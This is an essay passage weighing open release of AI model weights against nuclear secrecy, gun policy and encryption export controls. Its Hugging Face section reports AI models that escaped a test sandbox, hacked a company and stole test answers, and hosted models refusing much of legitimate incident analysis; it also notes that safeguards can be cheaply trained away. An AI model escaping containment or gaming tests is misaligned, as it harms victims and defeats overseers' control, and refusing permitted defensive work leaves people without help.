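By Bartha's test, the comparison fails for open release if nuclear weapons stayed rare because governments controlled the materials. Governments have also tried to control information, so it is possible to check which kind of control mattered.

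### What secrecy achieved

The physicist Leó Szilárd thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, patented the idea, and assigned the patent to the British navy to keep it secret. After German chemists discovered fission at the end of 1938, he asked physicists in America, Britain and France to stop publishing on whether splitting uranium released enough neutrons to keep a reaction going. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris refused. In the spring of 1939 it published evidence that fission released neutrons, and then an estimate of how many. American physicists soon published too.

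The failed plan to keep the result secret is a closer parallel to releasing weights than anything involving uranium. It required everyone with the result to keep quiet, and one team defeated it. A promise among AI developers not to publish would be just as fragile.

Szilárd had more success in 1940, when American journals began to hold back papers on fission. Enrico Fermi's measurements of graphite stayed secret, and in 1941 German physicists, probably misled by impurities, wrongly concluded that graphite would not work in a reactor. They turned to heavy water, which was much harder to get, though historians disagree about how much this delayed them. But a young Soviet physicist, Georgy Flyorov, noticed that the Americans had stopped publishing on fission, and in 1942 he wrote to Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. Hatz cites the researcher Katja Grace's conclusion that Szilárd's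 efforts had limited or ambiguous success at best. Secrecy may have slowed the spread of the bomb, but it did not prevent it.

Spies then got around the much stricter secrecy of the wartime bomb project. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union detailed plans of the plutonium bomb. In 1949 American intelligence thought the Soviets would probably have a weapon by mid-1953, and possibly as early as 1950. The Soviets tested one that August. The historian David Holloway thought they could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without the stolen information, so even perfect secrecy would have delayed them by only two or three years. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose work Hatz also reviews, infers that rivals would also stay close behind a secret AI project.

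After the war the United States made nuclear secrecy permanent with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which restricted almost all information about making nuclear weapons and fissile material unless the government had cleared it. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because the restriction applies from the moment somebody thinks of it, even if they have never seen a government document.

In the 1960s the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in California tested how much protection secrecy gave. For its Nth Country Experiment, it hired physicists who had just finished their doctorates and knew nothing about weapons, and asked them to design a nuclear explosive from public sources. When they wanted to run a test, they described it on paper and weapons experts told them the result. By 1967 they had a credible design for a plutonium bomb. The experiment showed that secrecy was a weak barrier, but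 not that a bomb was easy to make, because the physicists did not have to obtain any plutonium.

The law came to court in 1979. Howard Morland, a journalist, had worked out the basic principle of the hydrogen bomb from public sources, interviews and tours of weapons plants, and a small magazine, *The Progressive*, planned to print his article. The government persuaded a federal judge in Wisconsin to forbid publication, which American courts almost never do. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper printed a letter containing much the same information. *The Progressive* published the article that November, and no appeal court decided whether the law was constitutional.

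No country is known to have built a hydrogen bomb because of Morland's article. A hydrogen bomb needs an ordinary atomic bomb to set it off, and that needs fissile material, so controlling the material was the protection that remained once the secret was out. If someone publishes the weights of a model that can plan cyberattacks, there is no comparable material to control.

Information did help nuclear weapons spread in some cases. Abdul Qadeer Khan took designs for enrichment centrifuges from the Netherlands in the 1970s, used them in Pakistan's bomb programme, and later ran a network that sold equipment and plans to other countries. Libya bought centrifuge parts and a bomb design from the network, but had no bomb when it gave up its programme in 2003. So stolen plans were of little use to a country that couldn't also build the factories.

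### What control of materials achieved

The first and most ambitious attempt to control nuclear materials worldwide was a plan that the American financier Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations in 1946. It proposed an international authority that would control uranium and have a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear work. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was running. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, so its material controls and inspections were never tried.

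Hatz cites a study by Boudreaux and others which concludes that Moscow saw the Baruch Plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. A treaty against open weights could meet the same suspicion from countries that rely on free models. Most of the capable open models are Chinese, while several of the companies that would gain from a ban are American and sell access to closed models.

Under the Atoms for Peace programme, which President Dwight Eisenhower announced in December 1953, the United States shared civilian nuclear technology with other countries, partly to win influence. India got a research reactor from Canada and heavy water for it from the United States, and promised to use them peacefully. It extracted plutonium from the reactor's fuel and in 1974 exploded what it called a peaceful nuclear device.

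India's promise failed, as did the clause in Meta's licence that prohibited military use. The test exposed weak control of nuclear material, and the suppliers responded by tightening that control. They listed items that they would export only under international inspection, and formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on export rules. Canada ended its nuclear co-operation with India. A developer that regrets releasing a model has no comparable support to withdraw, because its users don't need fuel, spare parts or advice from it.

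### Why only nine countries have the bomb

In the 1960s, well-informed people expected nuclear weapons to spread much further. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote in 1960 that every country able to make its own bomb had done so. In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. He was drawing on a secret study in which his defence secretary named eight countries likely to acquire them within ten years, including Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany. After India's test, the Central Intelligence Agency listed ten more countries that had the means and a motive.

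Only Pakistan, North Korea and South Africa have acquired the bomb since then, and South Africa dismantled its six weapons in 1989. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons they had inherited. The forecasters had assumed that a country would build the bomb as soon as it could. According to Robichaud, they were wrong mainly because most countries weighed the benefits and drawbacks and decided not to build it.

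The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 helped make that choice attractive. Members that had tested nuclear weapons agreed not to pass them on and to negotiate towards disarmament. Other members agreed not to acquire them and to accept inspections of their civilian plants, in return for help with nuclear power. Robichaud compares the early treaty to a white picket fence, because several countries with weapons programmes had not joined and checks were weak. It grew stronger as suppliers restricted exports and as the United States and the Soviet Union offered protection to allies that went without the bomb. Sanctions and Israel's air strikes on reactors in Iraq and Syria also made cheating riskier. Nearly every country has now joined, and most see little value in nuclear weapons.

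Neither secrecy nor control of materials therefore explains by itself why so few states have nuclear weapons. Controls made a bomb slower to build, more expensive and easier to detect, which gave diplomats time to persuade a government not to build one. About two dozen countries could probably still build one if they chose to.

Sastry and colleagues note that there has been no nuclear terrorism in nearly 80 years. Some terrorist groups wanted a bomb but could not get the material, and alliances and treaties did not dissuade them. Opponents of open release worry most about terrorists and criminals, so the part of the nuclear record that best fits their fear is also the part that depends most on controlling a physical substance. Screening orders of synthetic DNA might provide some of the same control for biology, but nothing similar exists for cyberattacks.

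Governments' decisions about nuclear weapons are a better precedent for the choices of AI developers than for those of people who download models. Only a few companies can train a leading model, and their governments can offer them contracts, threaten them with liability or reach an agreement with one another. Robichaud's conclusion that "the possible is not inevitable" is a fair reply to the claim that every powerful model will end up public. But the few governments that were unwilling to hold back each armed only themselves, while a single AI developer that was unwilling to hold back could supply the whole world.

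### What an imperfect comparison can teach

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and thinks that critics who list the differences between the two technologies overlook much of what the comparisons are for. Few of these works simply copy a nuclear policy. Some take warnings from nuclear history, such as from the Baruch Plan. Others borrow concepts for describing rivalry between states, or cite the bold proposals of the 1940s to justify discussing equally bold ones for AI. Weights don't have to resemble uranium for any of these uses, and lessons can also come from the differences.

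One of the borrowed concepts, the ability to tell permitted systems from forbidden ones, does apply to open release. A study of a 1987 missile treaty, which Hatz includes, argues that inspection depends on it. A developer that leaves virology out of a model's training data is trying to create such a difference, although fine-tuning can blur it. The 1946 plan also suggests an option between publishing a model and keeping it private. An international laboratory could hold the weights of the most powerful models and let approved researchers study them there. That would keep many of the benefits for safety research, but would not help a dissident who needs a private copy.

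Hatz's review can't show that the nuclear comparison leads to better policy. She included only works that draw on the nuclear record to make recommendations about AI, so most came from people who already found the comparison useful. She also groups the works under four problems, and the release of weights is not one of them.

### An atomic energy agency for AI

OpenAI's leaders wrote in 2023 that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for the most advanced AI. The IAEA, founded in 1957, sends inspectors to civilian nuclear plants to check that nobody is diverting material to weapons. Much of that work is bookkeeping. Inspectors take the amount of material that a plant had at the start of a period, add what arrived, subtract what left, and compare the answer with what they measure at the end:

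missing material = starting stock + arrivals − departures − final stock

If a plant starts with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 20 and ships out 30, it should have 90. If inspectors find only 82, eight kilograms are missing, which the IAEA treats as roughly enough for a bomb. Inspectors could account for AI chips in the same way. The method can't work for weights because copying a file leaves the original in place, so inspectors would find nothing missing however many copies had been taken.

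An agency could therefore do most of its work before release, by inspecting large data centres and testing new models. It would need agreement on what to look for, which Robichaud says exists for reactors but not yet for AI. It would also need almost every country with a leading developer to join. The IAEA can inspect only what governments have agreed to let it inspect, and in the 1990s it found that Iraq, Romania and North Korea had hidden nuclear work. While a country that cheats on the IAEA may get a bomb, one that let a company ignore an AI agency could make a forbidden model available to everyone, including people in countries that had obeyed.

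*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes backing such an agency with an agreement on access to chips, and suggests strengthening export controls on chips now to keep that option open. The agreement could put pressure on a government that refused to join, but it would come too late for any model whose weights were already public.

Gomes instead wants an international body similar to the IAEA to oversee hardware so that weights can stay open. Chips would report what kind of work they were doing in a form that their owners could not fake, and would limit large unverified jobs. People in poorer countries, who cannot train a leading model of their own, could still download one. The computer scientist Stuart Russell made a related suggestion in November 2026. Nobody can contain software after its release, he said in Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could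 put weapons in billions of hands* (2026), so manufacturers might build chips with a security lock that users could not remove.

A Cold War precedent shows why the lock would have to be in the chip. According to Klyman and Piliero, the United States shared with the Soviet Union the technology for permissive action links, locks that stop anyone without the right code from setting off a warhead. The lock is part of the weapon, so anyone who steals the weapon gets the lock too. A model's safeguards are also part of the model, but someone with the weights can train them away very cheaply.

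Locked chips would restore some of the physical control that release removes, but many supporters of open weights would reject them. A dissident who downloads a model to avoid a company's surveillance would be running it on a chip that someone else controls. Gomes lists civil liberties among the problems still to solve, along with old chips that have no lock. His evidence suggests that the old chips are a large problem, because people already run compressed versions of open models on ordinary computers. Even if every new chip had a lock from tomorrow, those computers could still run any model small enough to fit on them until they wore out.

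## Is releasing weights like letting everyone own a gun?

Nine governments have nuclear weapons, whereas American civilians own roughly 400 million guns. People who compare AI models to guns are therefore comparing them to a weapon that is already widespread, and the debate is about whether honest people are safer if they have it too. Supporters of release use arguments from gun owners, and critics use those of gun-control campaigners.

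### The armed-defender argument

Advocates of releasing weights have borrowed two arguments from gun owners. One is that a ban disarms only the people who obey it, as in the slogan "when AI is outlawed, only outlaws will have AI". The other is that armed defenders can stop or deter armed attackers. Astral Codex Ten calls people who make this argument the "good guy with an AI" people. Either argument could be right without the other. For example, a ban might fail to keep models from criminals, but defenders with the same models might still lose to those criminals.

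In *The AI Future Is for Everyone* (2026), a Wall Street Journal essay of 28 July, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called a balance of power the foundation of safety. According to the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026), he argued that broad access to powerful systems would deal with many dangers, including cyberattacks. He treated biological threats separately, saying governments and other institutions should coordinate on deploying advanced models responsibly.

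On 10 August, Zuckerberg published a longer version, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. He writes that if only one person had a superhuman AI for hacking, that person could break into almost any system, but if everyone had one, people would use it to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. All systems, he argues, would then become more secure than they are today.

The biological exception in the longer essay is also narrow. Zuckerberg wants AI companies to keep reducing biological risks in their models, but he recommends that governments control physical materials and approve new treatments faster. He would adjust the strategy if harmful examples began to emerge. That is a weak safeguard for open weights, because by then people would already have copies of the model that made the harm possible.

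His hacking example, in which everyone has the same AI, is also in tension with his claim elsewhere in the essay that defenders must always have more power and resources than the people they keep in check. He says there that the police and armed forces have more weapons than the public. In 2024, Time reported a similar argument from him, that governments and institutions with more computing power could check bad actors with less. If safety depends on defenders being stronger, someone must have something the public lacks. Zuckerberg accepts this to some extent, since he proposes giving the government unfinished versions of new models so that it can secure critical systems early. But as Hamza Tariq Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, told Time, not every large actor is benevolent.

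David Wroe of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute replied to the July essay in Open Forum. He says the "good guy with a gun" is a principle about rights, and that gun deaths show it fails as a policy for reducing harm. He also thinks the biological exception undermines the essay's case. If the strategy fails for the most dangerous use, he argues, it can't be very reliable for cyberattacks. This doesn't follow, because an engineer can repair a server overnight, but nobody can repair the human immune system that quickly. Wroe's better argument is that even if attack and defence eventually balance, there may be a very destructive period first.

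Some people who want some control also support open models. In *Why Don't We Put Handguns in the Convenience Aisle?* (Miessler, 2026), the security writer Daniel Miessler points out that handguns are available all over the world, but grocery shops don't stock them by the till. People sometimes have violent or suicidal impulses, and a small obstacle gives the impulse time to pass. He wants the most popular models, including open ones, to refuse harmful requests by default, although he knows that other models won't. He also wants everyone to have open models at least as good as the closed ones.

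### Where a model differs from a gun

An important similarity between guns and released models is that their makers can't stop a customer who turns out to be dangerous. But a gun is a single object that a shop sells to a particular person and the police can later take away. Lee (2025), in *Should We Treat Open-Source AI Like Digital Firearms?*, points out that guns can be tracked, licensed and revoked, while released models cannot be retracted. Gun controls such as licences and background checks would therefore work for a closed model, whose developer can check each customer, but would do little for an open one, which any licensed person could pass on.

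A gun can harm only people within range of whoever is holding it, whereas someone with enough hardware can run many copies of a model at once and attack computers in dozens of countries without leaving home. But most uses of a model are harmless, so the public would lose more from restrictions on models than from restrictions on guns.

The differences between guns and models matter most for the claim that defenders benefit. That claim is stronger for models in cybersecurity than it is for guns, because a model can help remove the weakness an attacker would exploit, which a gun cannot do. A model can find a flaw in software and write a correction that protects everyone who installs it, including people who have never used AI.

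Deterrence, however, is much weaker. In theory, concealed guns give even unarmed people some protection, because a mugger cannot tell who is armed. Hackers can test a target from a distance without that danger, and if the attempt fails they try the next one. Suppose that 99 of every 100 small websites have excellent AI defences. A mugger facing a 99 per cent chance of meeting an armed victim would probably give up, but a program that tried 10,000 websites would still get into 100 of them.

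### What happened when more Americans carried guns

Wroe mentions gun deaths without giving figures. Nearly 47,000 Americans died from gunshots in 2023, about 58 per cent of them by suicide. The total shows that guns do great harm, but not whether armed citizens also prevent some harm. Gun-rights writers make the same mistake in reverse. The Outdoor Wire's *We've Been Running a Huge, Real-World Experiment* (2026) observes that the United States is probably seeing record-low homicide after a massive expansion of the right to carry guns. Homicide rises and falls for many reasons, so neither observation shows what effect arming people had.

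Changes in state law provide a better test. In 1980, most American states either issued no permits to carry a concealed gun or let officials decide who deserved one (VerBruggen 2022, *More Guns, Same Amount of Crime?*). Many then adopted "shall-issue" laws, also called right-to-carry laws, which give a permit to anyone who meets set requirements. Because states changed their laws in different years, researchers can compare crime in states that had adopted these laws with crime in states that had not.

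In 1997 the economists John Lott and David Mustard used data from American counties between 1977 and 1992 to estimate that right-to-carry laws reduced murders by about 8 per cent, rapes by 5 per cent and aggravated assaults by 7 per cent. They calculated that there would have been about 1,570 fewer murders a year if the remaining states had adopted such laws in 1992. Lott expanded the argument in a book, *More Guns, Less Crime*, whose title became a slogan.

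Critics suspected that the trade in crack cocaine had skewed the comparison. In the late 1980s and early 1990s it drove up violence, especially in big cities, and many of those cities were in states that had kept strict laws. Right-to-carry states could therefore look safer even if their laws did nothing. In 2005 a committee of the National Research Council, which advised the US government, reanalysed the data. The estimates changed considerably when researchers added later years or controlled for different factors, and the committee concluded that the evidence did not show whether the laws raised or lowered crime. One member, the political scientist James Q. Wilson, dissented because he thought the evidence did show that the laws reduced murder.

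Later research has mostly suggested the opposite. In 2019 John Donohue, Abhay Aneja and Kyle Weber compared each state that adopted a right-to-carry law with a "synthetic" state, a weighted average of other states whose crime rates had followed a similar path before the law. For Texas, they built the comparison mostly from California and Wisconsin. Ten years after adoption, violent crime was 13 to 15 per cent higher than in the synthetic states.

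Donohue and another group of colleagues then studied 47 large cities between 1979 and 2019 to find out why. According to a summary by NCJA, an association of American criminal justice agencies, violent gun crime rose by 29 per cent and gun theft by 35 per cent after the laws, while the rate at which police solved violent crimes fell by 13 per cent. The researchers attributed about two-thirds of the increase in violent crime to gun theft and less effective policing. So the laws could increase crime even if The Outdoor Wire is right that permit holders rarely commit crimes.

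Many states have since dropped the permit requirement altogether. In *Guns in Public*, Parker describes her July 2026 study of 11 states that did so between 2015 and 2019. In the following year, violent crime rose by about 7 per cent and assaults with firearms by about 12 per cent, while assaults without firearms did not change significantly. This suggests that guns caused the increase, rather than a general rise in violence. But the states were less urban than average, and the figures cover only one year. Gun assaults also started rising after the laws passed but before they took effect. Parker attributes this to owners carrying early, but something else may already have been driving up gun violence in those states.

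RAND has reviewed the research on gun policy five times. The final edition, published in January (RAND, 2026), draws on 207 studies, compared with 67 in the first. According to *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals* (Napoletano, 2026), RAND gives its highest rating, "supportive", to the evidence that shall-issue laws increase homicides and violent crime. In *Billionaire-funded 5th edition of RAND's gun policy report*, the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group with its own stake in the question, objects to the funding, which came from Arnold Ventures. The funding is a reason to check the methods, but it doesn't show that the finding is wrong.

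These studies are good evidence against the general claim that arming honest people makes everyone safer, but poor evidence about AI. Having a language model doesn't make a street argument more likely to turn deadly, and criminals can download their own copy instead of stealing one from an honest owner. The research on guns also can't show whether making software flaws easier to find will help attackers or defenders more.

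The research does more to counter the claim that controls disarm only people who obey them. RAND is now more confident that requiring a permit to buy a gun may reduce homicides, and Napoletano reports moderate evidence that waiting periods reduce gun suicides and total homicides. Determined criminals can get around both kinds of law, but a control can save lives without stopping everyone. That supports Miessler's case for refusals in popular AI products, at least for impulsive harms such as suicide. The case is weaker for terrorist groups, which have time to find a model without safeguards.

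Somebody who thinks that owning a gun, or an AI, is a right could also accept every estimate of harm and still object to a ban. In its 2022 decision on guns, the Supreme Court relied on the Constitution's text and history and refused to weigh the right against public safety. Rosanna Smart, who helped lead the RAND project, told Governing that the finding on shall-issue laws was notable because the Court had just pushed stricter states towards adopting them.

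### Guns as files

Printable guns are much closer to model weights, because people share them as files. In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas group led by Cody Wilson, published plans for the Liberator, a single-shot pistol. Anyone with a suitable 3D printer could make nearly all its parts from plastic and use an ordinary nail as the firing pin. People downloaded the plans about 100,000 times in two days. The State Department then told Wilson to remove them, saying that posting them where foreigners could download them might be an illegal export of weapons data. He complied, but copies were already on file-sharing sites such as The Pirate Bay.

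In 2015 Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation sued, arguing among other things that the files were protected speech. They asked the courts to let them publish while the case continued. A federal appeals court refused in 2016, without deciding whether the files were speech. It reasoned that even if the government eventually won, anything posted in the meantime would stay online more or less forever. The same reasoning applies to releasing a model's weights for a trial period.

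The government changed its mind in 2018, under President Trump, and agreed in a settlement to let the company publish. Several states sued, and on 31 July a federal judge in Seattle blocked the release, but people had already downloaded files that Defense Distributed had put online a few days earlier. Wilson then began selling the files to American customers by post. In 2020 the government moved most of these files from the State Department's export rules to the Commerce Department's, which require permission before anyone posts ready-to-print gun files on the open internet. An appeals court let the change stand in 2021.

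Six years of litigation did not remove the Liberator from the internet or stop other people from designing better guns. In 2020 a designer in Germany who called himself JStark released the FGC-9, a semi-automatic weapon that people can make from printed parts and ordinary metal, without buying any component that European law controls. Rebels have used it against Myanmar's military government, and European police have found it in the hands of criminals and extremists, including people planning attacks. Both supporters and opponents of open weights could therefore cite the FGC-9.

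Shooting News Weekly's *The Authoritarian Mind* cites 3D-printed guns as proof that governments can't suppress a technology by targeting large organisations. It says controls on AI could work for a while, because data centres are large and use a lot of electricity, but argues that cheaper computing will eventually make them ineffective. The history of the Liberator supports this view once files have been published. It is weaker evidence about the earlier stage, when a model is being developed, because one person could design a plastic pistol, while training a leading model still takes a company's resources.

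Printed guns also haven't caused the wave of violence that some people feared in 2013. One reason is that someone with the file still needs a printer, ammunition, patience and some skill, and early designs could break after a few shots. Another is that an American who wants a gun can usually get a better one from a shop or a thief, so the files added little to the danger. They probably add more where guns are scarce. This is somewhat reassuring about releasing a model that is no better than those already available, but it offers very little reassurance about one that would give criminals an ability they lack.

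Kits have been a larger problem in the United States than printed guns. A kit contains unfinished parts that the buyer drills and assembles, and for years sellers offered many without serial numbers or background checks. Police asked the federal government to trace about 1,600 homemade guns without serial numbers, often called ghost guns, in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021. The government responded in 2022 with a rule that treated some kits as firearms, and manufacturers and gun owners challenged it.

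The Supreme Court upheld the rule in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* in March 2025, by seven votes to two. American law defines a firearm to include a weapon that someone can "readily" convert to fire a bullet. Justice Neil Gorsuch's opinion described one kit that a first-time user turned into a working pistol in 21 minutes. The Court did not decide whether the rule is valid for every kit, since some take much more work than others. Its decision concerned physical parts and did not cover files.

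A similar test for AI would judge a model by what someone can easily turn it into, not by how it behaves at release. Llama 2's refusals would have counted for little, since Gopal and colleagues removed them so cheaply. A regulator could require developers to test a model with its safeguards removed before publishing the weights. The test would be harder to apply to AI than to guns, because someone can adapt almost any capable model for some harmful purpose, while a pistol kit can become only a pistol. The regulator would have to decide which harmful purposes are serious enough to matter.

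### Who pays for the harm?

American gun law also covers whether makers should compensate victims. Starting in 1998, dozens of cities and counties sued gun companies, arguing that careless sales and marketing had helped arm criminals. Congress responded with the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act of 2005, which stops most lawsuits against makers and sellers over crimes committed with their guns. The law's supporters argued that a company shouldn't pay for a stranger's crime if it sold a legal product that worked as intended.

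The protection has exceptions. Victims can still sue a seller who supplied a gun to someone obviously dangerous, or a company that knowingly broke a law on sales or marketing. Families of people killed at Sandy Hook Elementary School in 2012 used the marketing exception to sue Remington, which made the rifle. Remington's insurers agreed to pay them $73 million in 2022. Mexico also sued American manufacturers, accusing them of helping dealers supply Mexican drug cartels. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that suit in June 2025 because Mexico had not plausibly shown that the companies deliberately assisted illegal sales.

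No comparable federal law protects AI developers. A victim can sue one, but would have to show that the developer's carelessness led to the injury. This is difficult with open weights, because one person may have removed the safeguards and another committed the crime, and the developer has no log of the model's output to either of them. Many victims might therefore go uncompensated even if Congress never grants developers immunity.

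Developers who want the gun industry's protection from lawsuits could argue that they can't supervise people who download a model and that the fear of being sued would stop small organisations from publishing anything. But gun companies also have duties. Dealers need a federal licence, must keep records and must check buyers' backgrounds, and a company that knowingly breaks such rules can lose its immunity. Protecting AI developers without giving them any duties would copy only half of this arrangement. A closer equivalent would protect a developer that tested its model without safeguards before release, but not one that skipped the tests or hid the results. The liability and insurance that Gopal and colleagues proposed for catastrophes would go further by making developers pay even if they had been careful.

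### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 a defender needed an open model. Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets, discovered that an AI system had broken into part of its network. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the attacker used a malicious dataset to run its own code on the company's computers, then stole credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face wanted AI to help it work out what had happened from the attack's log of more than 17,000 events.

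To investigate the attack, Hugging Face first tried leading closed models through their developers' APIs. This meant sending large numbers of real attack commands, which the providers' filters blocked because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company later named the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work". Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. Hugging Face says the analysis took hours instead of days, and that the stolen credentials in the log never left its network.

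At that point Hugging Face did not know who had attacked it. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models had carried out the attack, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased prototype. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking skills with their usual refusals reduced. The test environment was supposed to keep them off the internet, but they found a previously unknown software flaw and escaped through it. They then broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test.

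Supporters of open models quickly used the incident to make their case. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, cited it on 19 July to argue that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese ones handle. Two days later, OpenAI revealed that American models with reduced limits had carried out the attack. Zuckerberg says in his August essay that companies such as Hugging Face relied on open models to patch vulnerabilities, but Hugging Face's own disclosure describes the open model analysing the log, not repairing the flaw.

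The incident supports part of the armed-defender argument, since a legitimate defender needed help urgently and got it from an open model after closed models refused. But it doesn't support the idea that armed defenders deter attackers, because the attacker was software pursuing a high score, not a criminal who could be frightened. Forlini reports that most of its roughly 17,600 actions failed, yet it kept going. Platformer criticizes Zuckerberg's essay for treating AI safety as a matter of who holds power rather than whether people can control the systems they build, and nobody, good or bad, was controlling OpenAI's models when they attacked.

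AI companies can also arm defenders without releasing weights. OpenAI has a trusted access programme that gives approved security teams more freedom to use its models for this kind of work, but it admitted Hugging Face only after the attack, when access was less useful. A small hospital is even less likely than a well-known AI company to have arranged suitable access in advance. Hugging Face advises defenders to choose a capable model that they can run themselves and have it ready before an emergency, though it adds that its experience is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

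Defenders also may not need the most capable models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to read a log and reconstruct events, which may take less skill than discovering new flaws and breaking into a network. If so, developers could publish models that are good enough for investigations while holding back those that are much better at attacks. The two skills overlap, however, because working out how an attack was done takes some of the same knowledge as carrying one out.

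## Is releasing weights like exporting encryption?

The State Department relied on arms-export rules when it told Cody Wilson in 2013 to take down the plans for his printable pistol. It had used the same rules against encryption software in the 1990s. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Supporters of open weights often cite the history of encryption controls as evidence that such controls are futile. In their account, the government treated mathematics as a weapon, a programmer's encryption spread over the internet anyway, judges ruled that code is speech, and the government gave up. Corgea's *The Crypto Wars Are Back*, a 2026 post by a company that sells security software, argues that the controls handicapped only the people who obeyed them, and that the same fight has resumed over AI.

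Much of this is true, but the encryption controls worked for decades before they failed, prosecutors never explained why they dropped the case against the programmer, and the best-known court ruling lost its legal force within five months. Using this history to predict what would happen to controls on weights requires knowing why the encryption controls ended.

### Encryption as a munition

After the Second World War nearly all the customers for encryption were governments, so the United States classed every encryption device as a munition, whatever its purpose. Diffie and Landau (2005) write in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* that a company needed a separate licence for each foreign customer. Getting one could take months, and officials could refuse even if the customer could get the same thing from another country. Whitfield Diffie helped invent modern cryptography,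 and he and Landau both worked for Sun Microsystems, a computer maker that stood to gain from looser rules.

In the 1970s, academics began publishing research on encryption. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, wanted power over their papers similar to what the government claimed over nuclear secrets. It hoped that a committee of the American Council on Education would recommend legal limits, but the committee proposed only that authors submit papers voluntarily.

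The government did keep control of encryption products. American computer companies typically made more than half their sales abroad. Making separate versions for home and export was expensive, and foreign customers could see that theirs was inferior. Many companies therefore sold weak encryption to everyone, so the export rules also limited encryption inside the United States, where no law restricted its use.

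The two sides bargained mostly over the length of the key. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try, so a 56-bit key is about 65,000 (2<sup>16</sup>) times harder to guess than a 40-bit key.

| Date | What American companies could export fairly easily | Possible keys |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Approved software with 40-bit keys | About 1.1 trillion |
| 1997 | 56-bit keys, if the company promised to build in a way to recover them | About 72,000 trillion |
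| September 1998 | 56-bit keys without that promise | The same |
| January 2000 | Keys of any length, for most customers | About 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup> for a 128-bit key |

A personal computer of 1992 could break a 40-bit key in about a month. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, found a 56-bit key in 56 hours with a machine that had cost less than $250,000. Two months later the government relaxed its export rules for 56-bit keys, but by then customers wanted 128-bit keys.

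### PGP and the Clipper chip

In 1991 the American programmer Philip Zimmermann finished Pretty Good Privacy, or PGP, a free program for encrypting email with keys far longer than the export rules allowed. He gave it to friends, and that June somebody posted it on Usenet, a network of online discussion groups. It soon spread around the world. Customs officials investigated Zimmermann for about three years. His lawyer, Philip Dubois, wrote in *Dubois' correspondence* that breaking the export law carried up to ten years in prison and a million-dollar fine.

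Prosecutors closed the case on 11 January 1996. IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* reports that they refused to say why, and that Zimmermann had always denied putting the program on the internet. William Keane, one of the prosecutors, warned people not to conclude that "the Internet is now free for export". McCullagh (1996) passed his remark on to a mailing list in *Zimmermann case is dropped*.

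Diffie and Landau suspect that a book influenced the decision not to prosecute Zimmermann. MIT Press had published PGP's source code in a typeface that computers could easily scan, and the government did not challenge the book's export. Their explanation is plausible, but prosecutors may simply have lacked proof that Zimmermann had exported anything. Nobody could get PGP back once it was released, but the export rules still constrained companies, which went on selling products with weaker encryption abroad for several more years.

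In 1993 the government tried to promote strong encryption that it could still decrypt. Its Clipper chip would encrypt telephone calls with an 80-bit key. Two federal agencies would each hold half of every chip's key and would give the halves to investigators with legal authority. The next year Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that users could evade this system. Each chip sent a block of data that identified its key to investigators, but the receiving chip checked the block so loosely that a user could find a fake one that passed in about 65,000 tries. The government adopted the standard, but few people bought the chip.

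Clipper is a useful precedent for the locks that Gomes and Stuart Russell propose putting in AI chips. It failed partly because people could choose encryption that had no trapdoor. Buyers of advanced AI chips have far fewer alternatives, so a lock might survive longer in the market. But Blaze's discovery suggests that outsiders should test any such lock before governments rely on it.

### What the courts decided

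Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote Snuffle, an encryption program less than four printed pages long, and asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish it. The department said he did, and at first applied the same rule to his academic paper about the program. Bernstein wrote Snuffle partly to make a political argument. The rules covered encryption but not hash functions, which turn data into a short fingerprint, and he wanted to show how easily a hash function could become the core of an encryption system.

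Bernstein sued in 1995 and won in the trial court. In December 1996 the government moved most civilian encryption from the State Department's munitions list to Commerce Department control, under the Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996). Researchers still needed a licence to post encryption code online, though anyone could send the same code abroad in a printed book.

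On 6 May 1999 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled two to one for Bernstein in *Bernstein v. USDOJ*. The majority relied on the difference between source code, which programmers write and read, and object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. The judges reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. The dissenting judge answered that most people want encryption code for what it does and have no interest in reading it.

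The majority objected to the licensing system. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export conflicted with national security or foreign policy, cases sent to the president had no deadline, and applicants could not appeal to a court. The judges stressed that they were not calling all software expressive, and they gave no opinion on object code.

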